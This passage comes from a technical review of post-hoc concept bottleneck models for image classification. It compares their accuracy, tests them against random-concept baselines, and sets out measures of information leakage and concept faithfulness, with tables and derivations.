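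The same paper lists PCBM results from an early version of the PCBM paper. It gives 56.00% for a PCBM with text concepts on CIFAR-100, but the final version of the PCBM paper reports 60.0%. Label-free CBM's lead is therefore about five points rather than nine.

Accuracy losses grow with fewer weights. Srivastava and colleagues retrained Label-free CBM at an NEC of 5 and compared it with their own VLG-CBM. The dense results for the same backbones come from Oikarinen and colleagues.

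| Dataset | Backbone | Dense standard | Label-free CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 88.80% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.10% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 76.70% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

Reducing the weights per class from about 35 to 5 lowered Label-free CBM's accuracy by almost 12 points on ImageNet and, from a similar starting level, by 21 points on CUB. VLG-CBM seems to avoid most of this loss. Its ImageNet accuracy averaged 73.98% over six NEC levels from 5 to 30, less than a point above its accuracy at NEC 5.

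However, VLG-CBM's detector searches each training image only for the concepts of that image's class, which gives the model an advantage largely unrelated to the concepts' meaning. De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM came close to the full network's accuracy on CUB with only one or two concepts per prediction, even when the concepts were random words. When they had the detector search every image for every concept, the model reached 69.12% on CUB with an average of five contributing concepts (an NCC of 5). This is probably a better estimate of how accurate VLG-CBM's concepts allow it to be at this sparsity than the 75.79% in the table, although NCC and NEC are different measures.

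### Concepts taken from the network

A bottleneck built from concepts the network has already learned should lose less of the network's information than one built from a list written in advance. Results for the mechanistic CBM of De Santis and colleagues support this. The table compares it with other bottlenecks on the same backbones at an NCC of 5. ISIC2018 contains images of skin lesions in seven classes.

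| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, every image searched | 69.12% | 64.55% | not feasible |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |

The mechanistic CBM lost three points of accuracy on birds (CUB), four on ImageNet and almost seven on skin lesions (ISIC2018). Some kinds of lesion are much rarer than others, and averaging accuracy over the classes reduced the skin lesion gap to about five points. Accuracy improved with more concepts. Averaged over six NCC levels from 5 to 30, it was 74.18% on CUB, 75.51% on ISIC2018 and 73.64% on ImageNet. The VLG-CBM result for ImageNet is missing because searching every image would have taken about 300 days on one GPU.

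PCBM-ReD comes even closer to its backbone's accuracy. Gong and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets with CLIP ViT-L/14, where it averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe. LaBo averaged 85.72%, and Res-CBM, which fills gaps in a concept set by adding new concepts instead of a residual, averaged 83.39%. PCBM-ReD fell furthest below the probe on skin lesions (1.8 points) and satellite images (1.7 points), and was slightly more accurate than the probe on ImageNet and CUB.

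These results give little indication of how much accuracy a short explanation would lose, because PCBM-ReD may use hundreds of concepts for one image. With so few restrictions, it should match a dense probe. Without any training on the task, it also matches the accuracy that CLIP gets by comparing the image with the class names (69.73% on average, against 69.69% for CLIP). The reconstructed embedding evidently keeps nearly everything the classification needs.

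*AnyBottle* uses fewer concepts, but its accuracy is still close to that of its teacher model. It was 1.1 points more accurate on flowers, 1.8 points less accurate on dog breeds and 2.2 points less accurate on skin lesions. On the other three image datasets, the difference was at most 0.3 points.

Its teacher, however, is a small two-layer network whose input is the average of the embeddings of all patches of an image, while each concept score keeps the strongest response in any single patch. A small detail can therefore count fully in the bottleneck but almost disappear in the teacher's average. This may be why the bottleneck is sometimes more accurate, and the accuracy gap reflects this difference in input as well as the effect of the bottleneck.

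### What the concepts and the backbone contribute

Using a concept set can lower accuracy because the set lacks information the task requires, or because the model scores the concepts badly. One way to tell these causes apart is to train a classifier on the true concept labels, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* does. If this classifier is also less accurate than the original network, the set is incomplete.

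On CUB, the accuracy loss probably comes from errors in the concept scores. After the clean-up by Koh and colleagues, all birds of a species have the same 112 concept labels, which should be enough to identify nearly every species. On CIFAR-100, missing concepts are the more likely cause, because the larger set of text concepts improved accuracy so much, although part of that gain may come from the switch to text vectors.

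*AnyBottle* gives a cleaner example because it keeps the backbone and the pool of concepts the same. On skin lesions, accuracy was 11.7 points below the teacher's with about 428 randomly selected concepts, but only 2.2 points below with a guided selection of 447. The method still cannot use a concept that the pool lacks, even if the teacher relies on it.

Accuracy also depends on which vision-language model supplies the target scores that the concept layer learns to reproduce from the backbone's embeddings. Tapli and colleagues built bottlenecks for ImageNet100 from four backbones and four vision-language models. The table shows the most accurate of these vision-language models (SigLIP), the least accurate (SAIL), and CLIP.

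| Backbone | Linear probe | SigLIP scores | CLIP scores | SAIL scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 89.16% | 85.56% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 91.74% | 92.22% | 89.28% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 93.66% | 88.40% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 95.84% | 93.56% |

With a ResNet-50, the choice between SigLIP and SAIL changed accuracy by 4.6 points. SAIL best separated suitable concepts from Roman law concepts on the group's entropy measure, so a model that is good for judging a concept set is not necessarily the best one for scoring it.

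These models include a training step meant to recover accuracy without a side channel. Tapli and colleagues first train a linear probe on the backbone, then use knowledge distillation to train the bottleneck's final layer to match both the true classes and the probe's outputs. The probe's outputs carry more information than the labels because they also show which wrong classes were nearly right. The finished model does not include the probe.

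With a ResNet-50 and SAIL scores, distillation raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.27% to 85.47%, about a third of the way to the probe's 91.30%. On Places365, accuracy rose only from 33.64% to 35.44%, far below the probe's 47.33%. Part of the remaining gap comes from a ReLU that the group put in the concept layer so that the model would no longer collapse into a single linear function of the embedding. They note that this lowers accuracy somewhat. They also warn that the distilled models still need tests for leakage.

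The accuracy a bottleneck can reach depends mainly on its backbone. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the Perception Encoder raised the probe's accuracy by 5.3 points and that of the bottleneck with SigLIP scores by 6.0, so the gap between them shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4. Higher accuracy in a table of published models therefore may not mean a better bottleneck. Tapli and colleagues report 92.50% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.13% for Label-free CBM, but their model uses the Perception Encoder. Label-free CBM uses a CLIP ResNet-50, on which even a dense linear probe reaches only 70.10%.

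## Why high accuracy does not show that the concepts are meaningful

A bottleneck doesn't use the names of its concepts to compute a prediction, so swapping the names "beak" and "wheel" in a finished model would not change its accuracy. High accuracy could still be a sign that the concept vectors are well chosen. Researchers can test this by replacing the vectors with random ones.

### Replacing the concepts with random vectors

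In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) filled each concept vector with random numbers from a normal distribution and scaled it to length 1, so the vectors represented no concepts. They kept the backbone and the random vectors fixed and trained only the final linear layer, with the usual elastic-net penalty. For comparison, they built PCBMs, Label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs with named concepts from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3.

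On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random vectors. The results were similar on CUB, CIFAR-10 and Elements, a collection of synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes.

The group also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the embedding from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added vectors, which means the scores retained more of the embedding for the final predictor to use. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar result from the 2023 work on LM4CV, where a randomly selected list of concepts came close to the accuracy of a carefully selected one as the number of concepts grew.

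### How random directions imitate a linear classifier

Srivastava and colleagues proved how well this imitation must work. Suppose a dense linear probe computes the logit of a class as $w\cdot z+b$, where *z* is an embedding with *d* dimensions. The bottleneck has *k* random vectors, which form the rows of a matrix *R*, so its concept scores are *Rz*. The proof has four steps:

1. The final predictor multiplies the scores by weights *v*. Its logit is $v\cdot(Rz)+b' = (R^\top v)\cdot z+b'$. It therefore acts like a linear probe whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the *k* random directions.
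2. The constant *b′* can remove any difference between the average logits. The mean squared error is then the variance of $(w-R^\top v)\cdot z$. This is at most $\lambda_{\max}\|w-R^\top v\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the embeddings along any direction.
3. A suitable *v* brings $R^\top v$ as close to *w* as possible. What remains is the part of *w* that is perpendicular to all *k* random directions.
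4. Random directions favour no part of the space. On average, they capture a share *k/d* of the squared length of *w* and miss the rest.

The expected error is therefore

$$E(k)\ \le\ \begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2, & k<d,\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d.\end{cases}$$

For an embedding with 1,024 dimensions and 256 random concepts, the factor 1 − *k/d* is 1 − 256/1,024 = 0.75, so the expected error is at most three quarters of $\lambda_{\max}\|w\|^2$. If the embedding dimensions are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, the expected error equals this bound. The random concepts then reproduce about a quarter of the original logit's variance, and the correlation between the imitation and the original is about 0.5. The correlation rises to about 0.71 with 512 random concepts, and with 1,024 the imitation is perfect.

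Some published bottlenecks, such as Label-free CBM's ImageNet model, are large enough for this last case. Without the sparsity penalty, the same number of random vectors could match any linear probe on that model's backbone.

### Why fewer directions are often enough

Random concepts do well even when there are far fewer of them than dimensions, which a correlation of 0.5 would not explain. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for embeddings that spread out equally in every direction. Real embeddings seem to lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the embedding space.

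The simplest such surface is a flat one. Suppose all embeddings lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace, so that each is $z=Ua$, where the columns of *U* are *m* perpendicular directions and *a* contains the coordinates. The random scores are then $s=RUa$. If *k* is at least *m*, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that one can recover the embedding exactly:

$$z = U(RU)^{+}s,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves a least-squares problem. If the 1,024-dimensional embeddings had only 100 independent directions, 100 random concepts would be enough. The recovery is linear, so a linear predictor can carry it out as part of its weights.

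For a curved surface, the group uses a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The original lemma concerns a finite set of points. It guarantees that a random projection into enough dimensions changes the distances between them only slightly. The version for surfaces covers all points on the surface at once. To keep every distance within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability 1 − *p*, the number of random directions must be of the order

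$$k = O\!\left(\frac{m\,\log\!\big(dVR_M\,\tau^{-1}\varepsilon^{-1}\big)\,\log(1/p)}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right).$$

Here *m* is the dimension of the surface, *V* is its volume, $R_M$ measures its regularity, and 1/τ limits how sharply it bends. The required number of random concepts grows in proportion to *m* but only with the logarithm of *d*. A larger backbone therefore does not require many more of them if its embeddings still lie on a surface of about the same dimension.

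The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it cannot give the number for a particular backbone. It also guarantees only that the information survives, and a predictor may need to be nonlinear to use that information if the surface is strongly curved. The linear decoder's falling error is more direct evidence that a linear layer can use much of the information in the random scores.

### What leakage is and how to measure it

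With random vectors, everything the predictor uses is leakage: it helps predict the class but is not part of any named concept.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) is an early report of leakage. Srivastava and colleagues credit it, along with work by a second group that year, with finding that learned concept scores can carry information about the task even when the concepts are irrelevant to it. Leakage appeared in sequentially trained models much as it did in jointly trained ones. This matters for PCBMs because their concept scores are also fixed before the predictor is fitted.

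Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the idea into two measures. They use the entropy *H*(*y*), which is the uncertainty about *y*, and the mutual information *I*(*a*; *b*), which is how much knowing *a* reduces the uncertainty about *b*. With $c_i$ for the true value of concept *i* and $\hat c_i$ for its score, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

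$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\ I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)\}}{H(y)}.$$

It measures how much more the score reveals about the class than the true concept does. The interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. With $r(a,b)$ for the mutual information of *a* and *b* divided by $\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, it is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\ r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-r(c_i,c_j)\}.$$

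One of the group's test tasks has two yes-or-no concepts, and the class is 1 if at least one of them is present. In a hypothetical case, all four combinations are equally common, and the score for the first concept is 0.9 whenever that concept is present. When it is absent, the score is 0.4 if the second concept is present and 0.1 if both are absent. With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept accuracy is 100%. But the class is 1 whenever the score is above 0.25 and 0 otherwise, so this score alone determines the class. The true concept removes only 38% of the uncertainty about the class, so the CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

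High accuracy can hide such cases in trained models too. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on a synthetic dataset, both with concept and task accuracies of about 99%. When they replaced the concept scores with the true concepts, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 30 points short of what its final layer could have reached. Both CTL and ICL correctly showed that the second model was leakier. Across eight test settings, this kind of loss had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with CTL and −0.06 to 0.82 with an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS). The OIS is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others, and its results varied widely between runs.

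The group also found that leakage rose when training put little weight on the concept labels and when the concept scores were unbounded logits instead of probabilities. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when important concepts were missing from the list, and in seven of nine comparisons where the class depended on the concepts in a nonlinear way but the final layer was linear.

PCBMs commonly meet three of these conditions: their scores are unbounded, their final layer is linear, and their concept set is often incomplete. But the class labels never change a PCBM's concept vectors, so training cannot hide a code in them as in the invented example. The leaked information is already in the embedding, and the predictor uses whatever part of it remains after projection onto the concept vectors.

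Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training objective allows leakage because it requires each score to encode its concept but does not prevent it from encoding anything else. To test this, they left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then used one small network to predict each omitted property from the true concepts, and a second to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores. They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about the omitted property that was removed by adding the scores.

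In one test, the images showed a robot arm holding an object, and the task was to name the object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size. These concepts reveal little about shape, yet an ordinary concept bottleneck model named the shape with 99.9% accuracy and predicted the concepts perfectly. Its concept scores removed 28% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, which was not among the concepts, and 7% of the uncertainty about its vertical position. Neither position was relevant to the task.

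Leakage and wrong concept scores are separate problems. In a test by Schmalwasser and colleagues on Elements, a PCBM trained on correct labels from the task's own images got every concept right, but a leakage measure still showed that its final layer used extra information. Shifted data or wrong labels can make concept scores wrong even in a model that leaks little.

### Using fewer concepts per class

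Srivastava and colleagues proposed keeping the number of effective concepts (NEC) small to limit leakage. Random concepts can imitate a linear probe only by combining many directions. Of 1,024 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the best five capture only about 5% of the squared length of a given weight vector. A concept vector that relates to the class can capture far more alone.

The group tested random concepts at an NEC of 5. On CIFAR-100 they used 1,024 random vectors, as many as the embedding has dimensions, so only the limit on the weights could lower accuracy.

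| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

The limit works as intended on CIFAR-100, where random concepts reach less than half the accuracy of VLG-CBM. In the experiment that matched only the number of concepts, random and named concepts had nearly equal accuracy.

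The remedy fails on CUB when the backbone has already learned the bird species. A model with random concepts reaches 68.91% accuracy, 15 points above Label-free CBM and seven points below VLG-CBM. Its average accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30 is 73.44%, compared with 75.82% for VLG-CBM.

The likely reason is that such a backbone places images of each species close together and far from other species, so almost any small set of directions can separate them. Results with other backbones fit this explanation. With CLIP, which was not trained on the species labels, random concepts reach only 25.37% accuracy on the same birds. On ImageNet, their accuracy drops from 41.49% to 18.04% when CLIP replaces the backbone trained on ImageNet. Label-free CBM may do worse than random on CUB because many of its concept vectors overlap, while random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

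A small NEC also does not help if individual concept scores already encode the class. This can happen in VLG-CBM because of how its detector labels the training images. Five weights per class are then enough for high accuracy, because the concept scores act as class detectors.

### Passing only yes or no

In the invented example above, a hard model, which passes on only 0s and 1s, would round both 0.4 and 0.1 to 0, removing the hidden information. Parisini and colleagues trained hard models whose final predictor learned from the true concept labels, and both CTL and ICL stayed close to zero on every dataset.

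Almudévar and colleagues, by contrast, report that hard models do not systematically remove unwanted information. The two findings are compatible because they measure the information in the scores before rounding, while the final predictor receives only the rounded values, which carry less. On the robot-arm images, an autoregressive model, which also passes on yes-or-no concepts, classified the shape correctly only 24.2% of the time. The other 75 points of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from information outside the concepts.

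The drawback is lower accuracy whenever the concept set is incomplete. In the CUB experiments of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a hard model with independently trained parts was 64.4% accurate, compared with 70.8% for a soft model with jointly trained parts.

A post-hoc bottleneck usually lacks the true labels that make this remedy work. Its builder would have to round the concept scores and train the predictor on those instead. But even scores on random vectors still carry a good deal of information after rounding. If two image embeddings are 60 degrees apart, their scores on a random vector have opposite signs one time in three. The signs from a few hundred random vectors are enough to estimate the angle between two embeddings, and therefore to tell many classes apart. Rounding limits how much information each score can carry, but it does not ensure that the score reflects the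 concept it is named after.

### Penalizing extra information

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing restriction to the training objective, which gives their Minimal CBM. For each concept, it minimizes $I(z_j;x\mid c_j)$, the information that the score $z_j$ contains about the image *x* beyond the true concept $c_j$. Under their assumptions, this becomes a simple squared error. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to

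$$\sum_j (z_j-t_j)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases}+3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present},\\ -3 & \text{if it is absent}.\end{cases}$$

All images with the concept should get one score, and all images without it should get another. The loss penalizes variation within either group because it could carry hidden information.

The table compares an ordinary model with the Minimal CBM at its strongest penalty. "Leftover" is the share of uncertainty the scores remove about left-out, task-related properties. Shapes3D contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and AwA2 is a newer version of the 2009 animal collection.

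| Dataset | Leftover, ordinary | Leftover, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two synthetic datasets, the penalty removed all the leftover information, along with the accuracy that depended on it. The paper rightly does not count this as a failure, because the concepts could not support the higher accuracy. The effect was much smaller on photographs. The scores for CIFAR-10 kept nearly all the leftover information, and the change on CUB was about as large as the variation between runs. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB.

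The Minimal CBM needs concept labels for its training images, and its training can change the network that computes the concept scores. When the backbone is frozen and the concept layer is linear, as in a PCBM, minimizing the penalty amounts to fitting an ordinary least-squares probe to the labels. A PCBM would therefore gain little from it besides another way to learn concept vectors.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalizes all the information the concepts contain about the image, while rewarding information about the class. On CUB, this raised the accuracy of a jointly trained soft model from 70.8% to 72.7% and cut its OIS from 4.69 to 2.01. For a hard model with independently trained parts, the OIS fell only slightly, from 3.77 to 3.58.

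There are two reasons for caution. First, Parisini and colleagues found the OIS unreliable, and it was well above zero even for their hard models, which should not leak. Second, the penalty did not always have its intended effect, since ordinary concept bottleneck models had less information about the image than the penalized ones. The paper's explanation is that ordinary models also discard useful information, whereas the penalized ones keep what the class requires. If so, the improvement comes at least partly from something other than compression.

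### The linearity problem

Tapli and colleagues instead blame the use of two consecutive linear layers. Two such layers can be collapsed into one, so the researchers consider the concepts between them mathematically redundant, which they call the linearity problem. Their linear models were more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100 when the concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law.

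The number of concepts explains much of this result. The group used 2,500 random strings with a ResNet-50, whose embedding has 2,048 dimensions, and that is enough concepts to match any linear probe on the embedding. A PCBM with eight concepts is also linear but cannot match every probe, so linearity alone does not make the choice of concepts irrelevant.

One proposed remedy is to put a ReLU between two linear layers that compute the concept scores. On ImageNet100, this model reaches 85.47% accuracy with relevant concepts. With random strings as concepts, its accuracy falls by about 25 points and varies much more between runs. That still implies an accuracy of about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

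A ReLU therefore only reduces the problem. It makes it harder for the final layer to undo the concept layer, but it does not favour meaningful concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof for flat surfaces allows a nonlinear function after the random projection. If that function is invertible, a sufficiently flexible predictor can still recover the embedding.

Adding a nonlinear part can make the weights harder to read, depending on where it goes. In the group's detailed description of the method, the ReLU comes before the concept scores, so the final layer is still linear and each contribution is still a score times a weight. But no single direction in the embedding corresponds to a concept any more, so one can no longer compare two concepts by the angle between their vectors or combine the weights into one vector on the embedding.

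The paper's abstract instead describes a nonlinear layer between the concept scores and the classifier. If that layer mixed several concepts, the effect of one concept would depend on the others, and no single weight could describe it. A ReLU applied to each score separately would keep the weights readable, but it would set every negative score to zero. Two images that both score below zero on "stripes" would then count as equal on that concept.

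### The random baseline as a routine check

Since none of these remedies guarantees meaningful concepts, papers that report a bottleneck's accuracy should also report the accuracy of a random one. The comparison needs no concept labels, and only the final layer has to be trained again. A fair version has four steps:

1. Keep the backbone, the number of concepts and the standardization of the scores, and replace the concept vectors with random ones.
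2. Refit the final layer at the same NEC as the model whose explanations people will read.
3. Repeat this with several random draws, and report the average and the spread.
4. Run the whole method again with irrelevant names, such as random strings or legal terms, including any labelling by CLIP or an object detector.

The fourth step can catch leakage that a comparison with random vectors misses. In VLG-CBM, class information enters through the detector's labels, so a model with meaningless concept names could easily outperform random vectors even though its explanations would be useless to the user.

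If the named concepts do no better than either baseline, the model's accuracy is no evidence that they are meaningful. This was the case for Label-free CBM on CUB at an NEC of 5, where random vectors were 15 points more accurate. If the named concepts do clearly better, their vectors contain useful information that the baselines lack, but they may not match their names. To find out whether the "beak" vector responds to beaks, for example, someone still has to compare its scores on images with and without them.

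## Testing whether a concept score measures what its name says

A score for "striped" explains a prediction only if it is high for striped things and low for others, on the images that the classifier has to handle. This property is called concept faithfulness. Schmalwasser and colleagues define it through the expected error

$$J_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[L(s(x),\,c)\big],$$

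where $P_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of the task's images *x* and their true concepts *c*, *s*(*x*) are the concept scores and *L* is a loss. The scores are faithful if this error is as low as the concept layer can make it. That minimum can still be high if the frozen embedding lacks the information, so a builder should report the error itself.

A model without leakage can still be unfaithful. If a coin toss decided the score for "striped", the score would leak no information about the class, but it would be wrong half the time.

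Poor concept prediction and leakage may occur together. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a bottleneck on news articles and their photographs. The concepts it predicted worst leaked significantly more information about the class than the others. However, the "true" concept values were themselves similarity scores from CLIP and a text model, so the result gives little evidence about whether the scores match what people mean by the concepts.

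### The Elements experiment

Measuring faithfulness directly requires true concept labels, which the synthetic Elements images have. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, as in "red striped square". Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognise the objects in images containing several, then froze it as the backbone. The bottleneck had to sort images of single objects into 36 classes.

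The group built PCBMs from four sets of concept images, all with correct labels. For "striped", the images showed one of the following:

- a single striped object, as in the task
- several objects, all of them striped
- several objects, at least one of them striped
- abstract striped patterns that looked nothing like the task's images

They then tested each model with two final predictors. One was the usual kind, trained on the model's own concept scores, and the other applied the correct rules for turning concepts into classes. Unlike these fixed rules, a trained predictor can adapt to scores that don't measure the concepts they are named after.

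| Concept images | Concept accuracy on these images | Concept accuracy on task images | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

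The learned predictor had 100% accuracy in all four cases, so task accuracy did not reveal a problem. But with the concept vectors from abstract patterns, the correct rules identified only 21% of the objects.

The 77% concept accuracy in that row is also worse than it looks. Each object has only three concepts, one each for shape, colour and texture. If the 36 classes cover every combination, there are at least ten concepts in total, and a model that always answers "absent" is right at least 70% of the time. Concept accuracy should therefore be compared with this baseline.

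In the second row, concept accuracy is only 70%, but the correct rules work almost perfectly. This model's concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to vectors learned from the task's own labelled images, so their directions were nearly right. The low accuracy probably comes from the cut-off between "present" and "absent", which doesn't affect a rule that picks the highest-scoring shape, colour and texture. The cut-off also matters little to a PCBM, which uses the scores without one.

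### Concept images that differ from the task's images

Abstract patterns are an extreme case, but many PCBMs learn their concepts from one collection of photographs and apply them to another. To analyse this, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another:

$$J_{\text{task}} \ \le\ J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac12\, \hat d + \Omega + \lambda_{\text{ideal}}.$$

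The error on the task's images is at most the sum of four terms:

- $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the concept images.
- $\hat d$ measures how different the two sets of images are in the embedding space.
- Ω allows for the limited number of images.
- $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is the lowest combined error that any single concept layer could reach on both sets.

The group treats Ω as constant when comparing sets of equal size, and $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ as negligible because "striped" means the same in both sets. This leaves $\hat d$ as the main warning sign. The assumption about $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is debatable, because a shared meaning does not guarantee that a single direction in the embedding space can identify striped things in both sets.

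One can estimate $\hat d$ by training a linear classifier on the embeddings to tell concept images from task images. If the classifier's error on new images is ε, then

$$\hat d \approx 2(1-2\varepsilon).$$

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. An error of 0.1 gives a distance of 1.6, so the distance term alone adds 0.8 to the bound, although the average error on a yes-or-no concept cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore guarantees very little in such cases, and the distance estimate is more useful for comparing possible sets of concept images.

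The group paired the four Elements image sets in every combination and measured how much the concept error changed from one set to the other. The correlation between the estimated distance and this change was above 0.9. They repeated the test with photographs from CUB and Broden, after matching concepts such as "bill" with "beak" and "upperparts" with "body", and the correlation was above 0.85.

This shift test needs no concept labels for the task's images. But it can give false alarms, because a classifier may separate the concept images from the task's images by something irrelevant to the concept, such as sharpness. A large distance is a reason to look for concept images that are more like the task's, or to label some of the task's images by hand.

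### Systematic errors in surrogate labels

Learning the concepts from the task's own images avoids the shift, but the labels then usually come from another model, such as CLIP. How much harm the wrong labels do depends on their pattern as well as their number. For a linear concept layer trained with squared error or cross-entropy, the argument has three steps:

1. For one image, the gradient of the loss is the prediction minus the label, multiplied by the embedding *f*(*x*).
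2. Training on the surrogate labels $\tilde c$ ends when the average of this product is zero.
3. With the true labels *c* in place of the surrogate ones, the average gradient at the same weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c(x))\, f(x)\big].$$

If this average is zero for every concept and embedding dimension, the weights learned from the surrogate labels are also the best ones for the true labels.

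Suppose a model wrongly reports a boat in 10 of 100 photographs, and one embedding dimension is 1 for photographs with water and −1 for those without. If five of the errors occur in each group, the products of error and dimension value add up to 5 − 5 = 0. If all ten occur in photographs with water, the products add up to 10, an average of 0.1 per photograph. In that case, the concept layer learns to treat water as evidence of a boat.

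To test the effect of random errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues added 25% random noise to the true Elements labels. The resulting concept layer was still 98% accurate. If the noise flips labels between "present" and "absent", it doesn't strictly meet the condition above, because the direction of each error depends on the true label. But the average label is then 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it, which compresses the scores without changing their order or midpoint. A linear layer can therefore still learn the concept from enough images.

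The table compares this model with three that used surrogate labels. The noisy labels for CLIP and DINOv3, a newer vision model, came from the Label-free CBM method, and the Grounding DINO labels came from VLG-CBM.

| Concept labels | Concept accuracy on task images | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
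| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Grounding DINO's labels led to the highest concept accuracy of the three, but the correct rules then scored barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The detector labelled a few concepts perfectly, such as "triangle" and "blue", but often missed the others. The concept layer probably learned to predict "absent" for most of them, which is usually correct but does not identify the object.

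These models had learned mostly from natural images but were labelling plain geometric shapes on a white background, so the percentages don't predict how well they label photographs. But the pattern of errors extends beyond shapes. The group also checked 50 CUB concepts against human labels and found that the errors of all three models were significantly correlated with the embedding.

They suggest ranking sources of labels by the average size of this correlation. On Elements, the averages were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which ranks Grounding DINO first even though the correct rules worked worst with its labels. The differences are small, and correlation ignores how large the errors are. Computing it also requires true labels, which could be used to measure the concept error directly.

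Comparing concept vectors by their angle is no more reliable. The concept vectors of the model trained on noisy labels had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the reference vectors, even though the model's concept accuracy was 98%. Ramaswamy and colleagues had also found nearly perpendicular vectors that both detected the same concept reasonably well.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even moderate noise in the concept labels reduced task accuracy and made the models less interpretable. Most of the lost accuracy came from a small group of vulnerable concepts. This finding may differ from the earlier result because a linear layer on a frozen embedding is less able to memorise individual wrong labels than a full network.

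### Labels that depend on the class

VLG-CBM also introduces a systematic error, however good its detector is. It labels a visible concept 0 if the concept is not on the list for the image's class. These false zeros depend on the class, which the embedding often represents well, so they cannot average out.

De Santis and colleagues point out that if a concept has positive labels on only one class, learning it is nearly the same as learning the class. This explains why VLG-CBM did so well in their test with random words, where phrases such as "bird pizza" replaced the real concepts but kept their class assignments. When the detector instead searched every image for every phrase, accuracy with random words fell substantially. Real concepts then did slightly better than random ones, but only when the model used few concepts per prediction.

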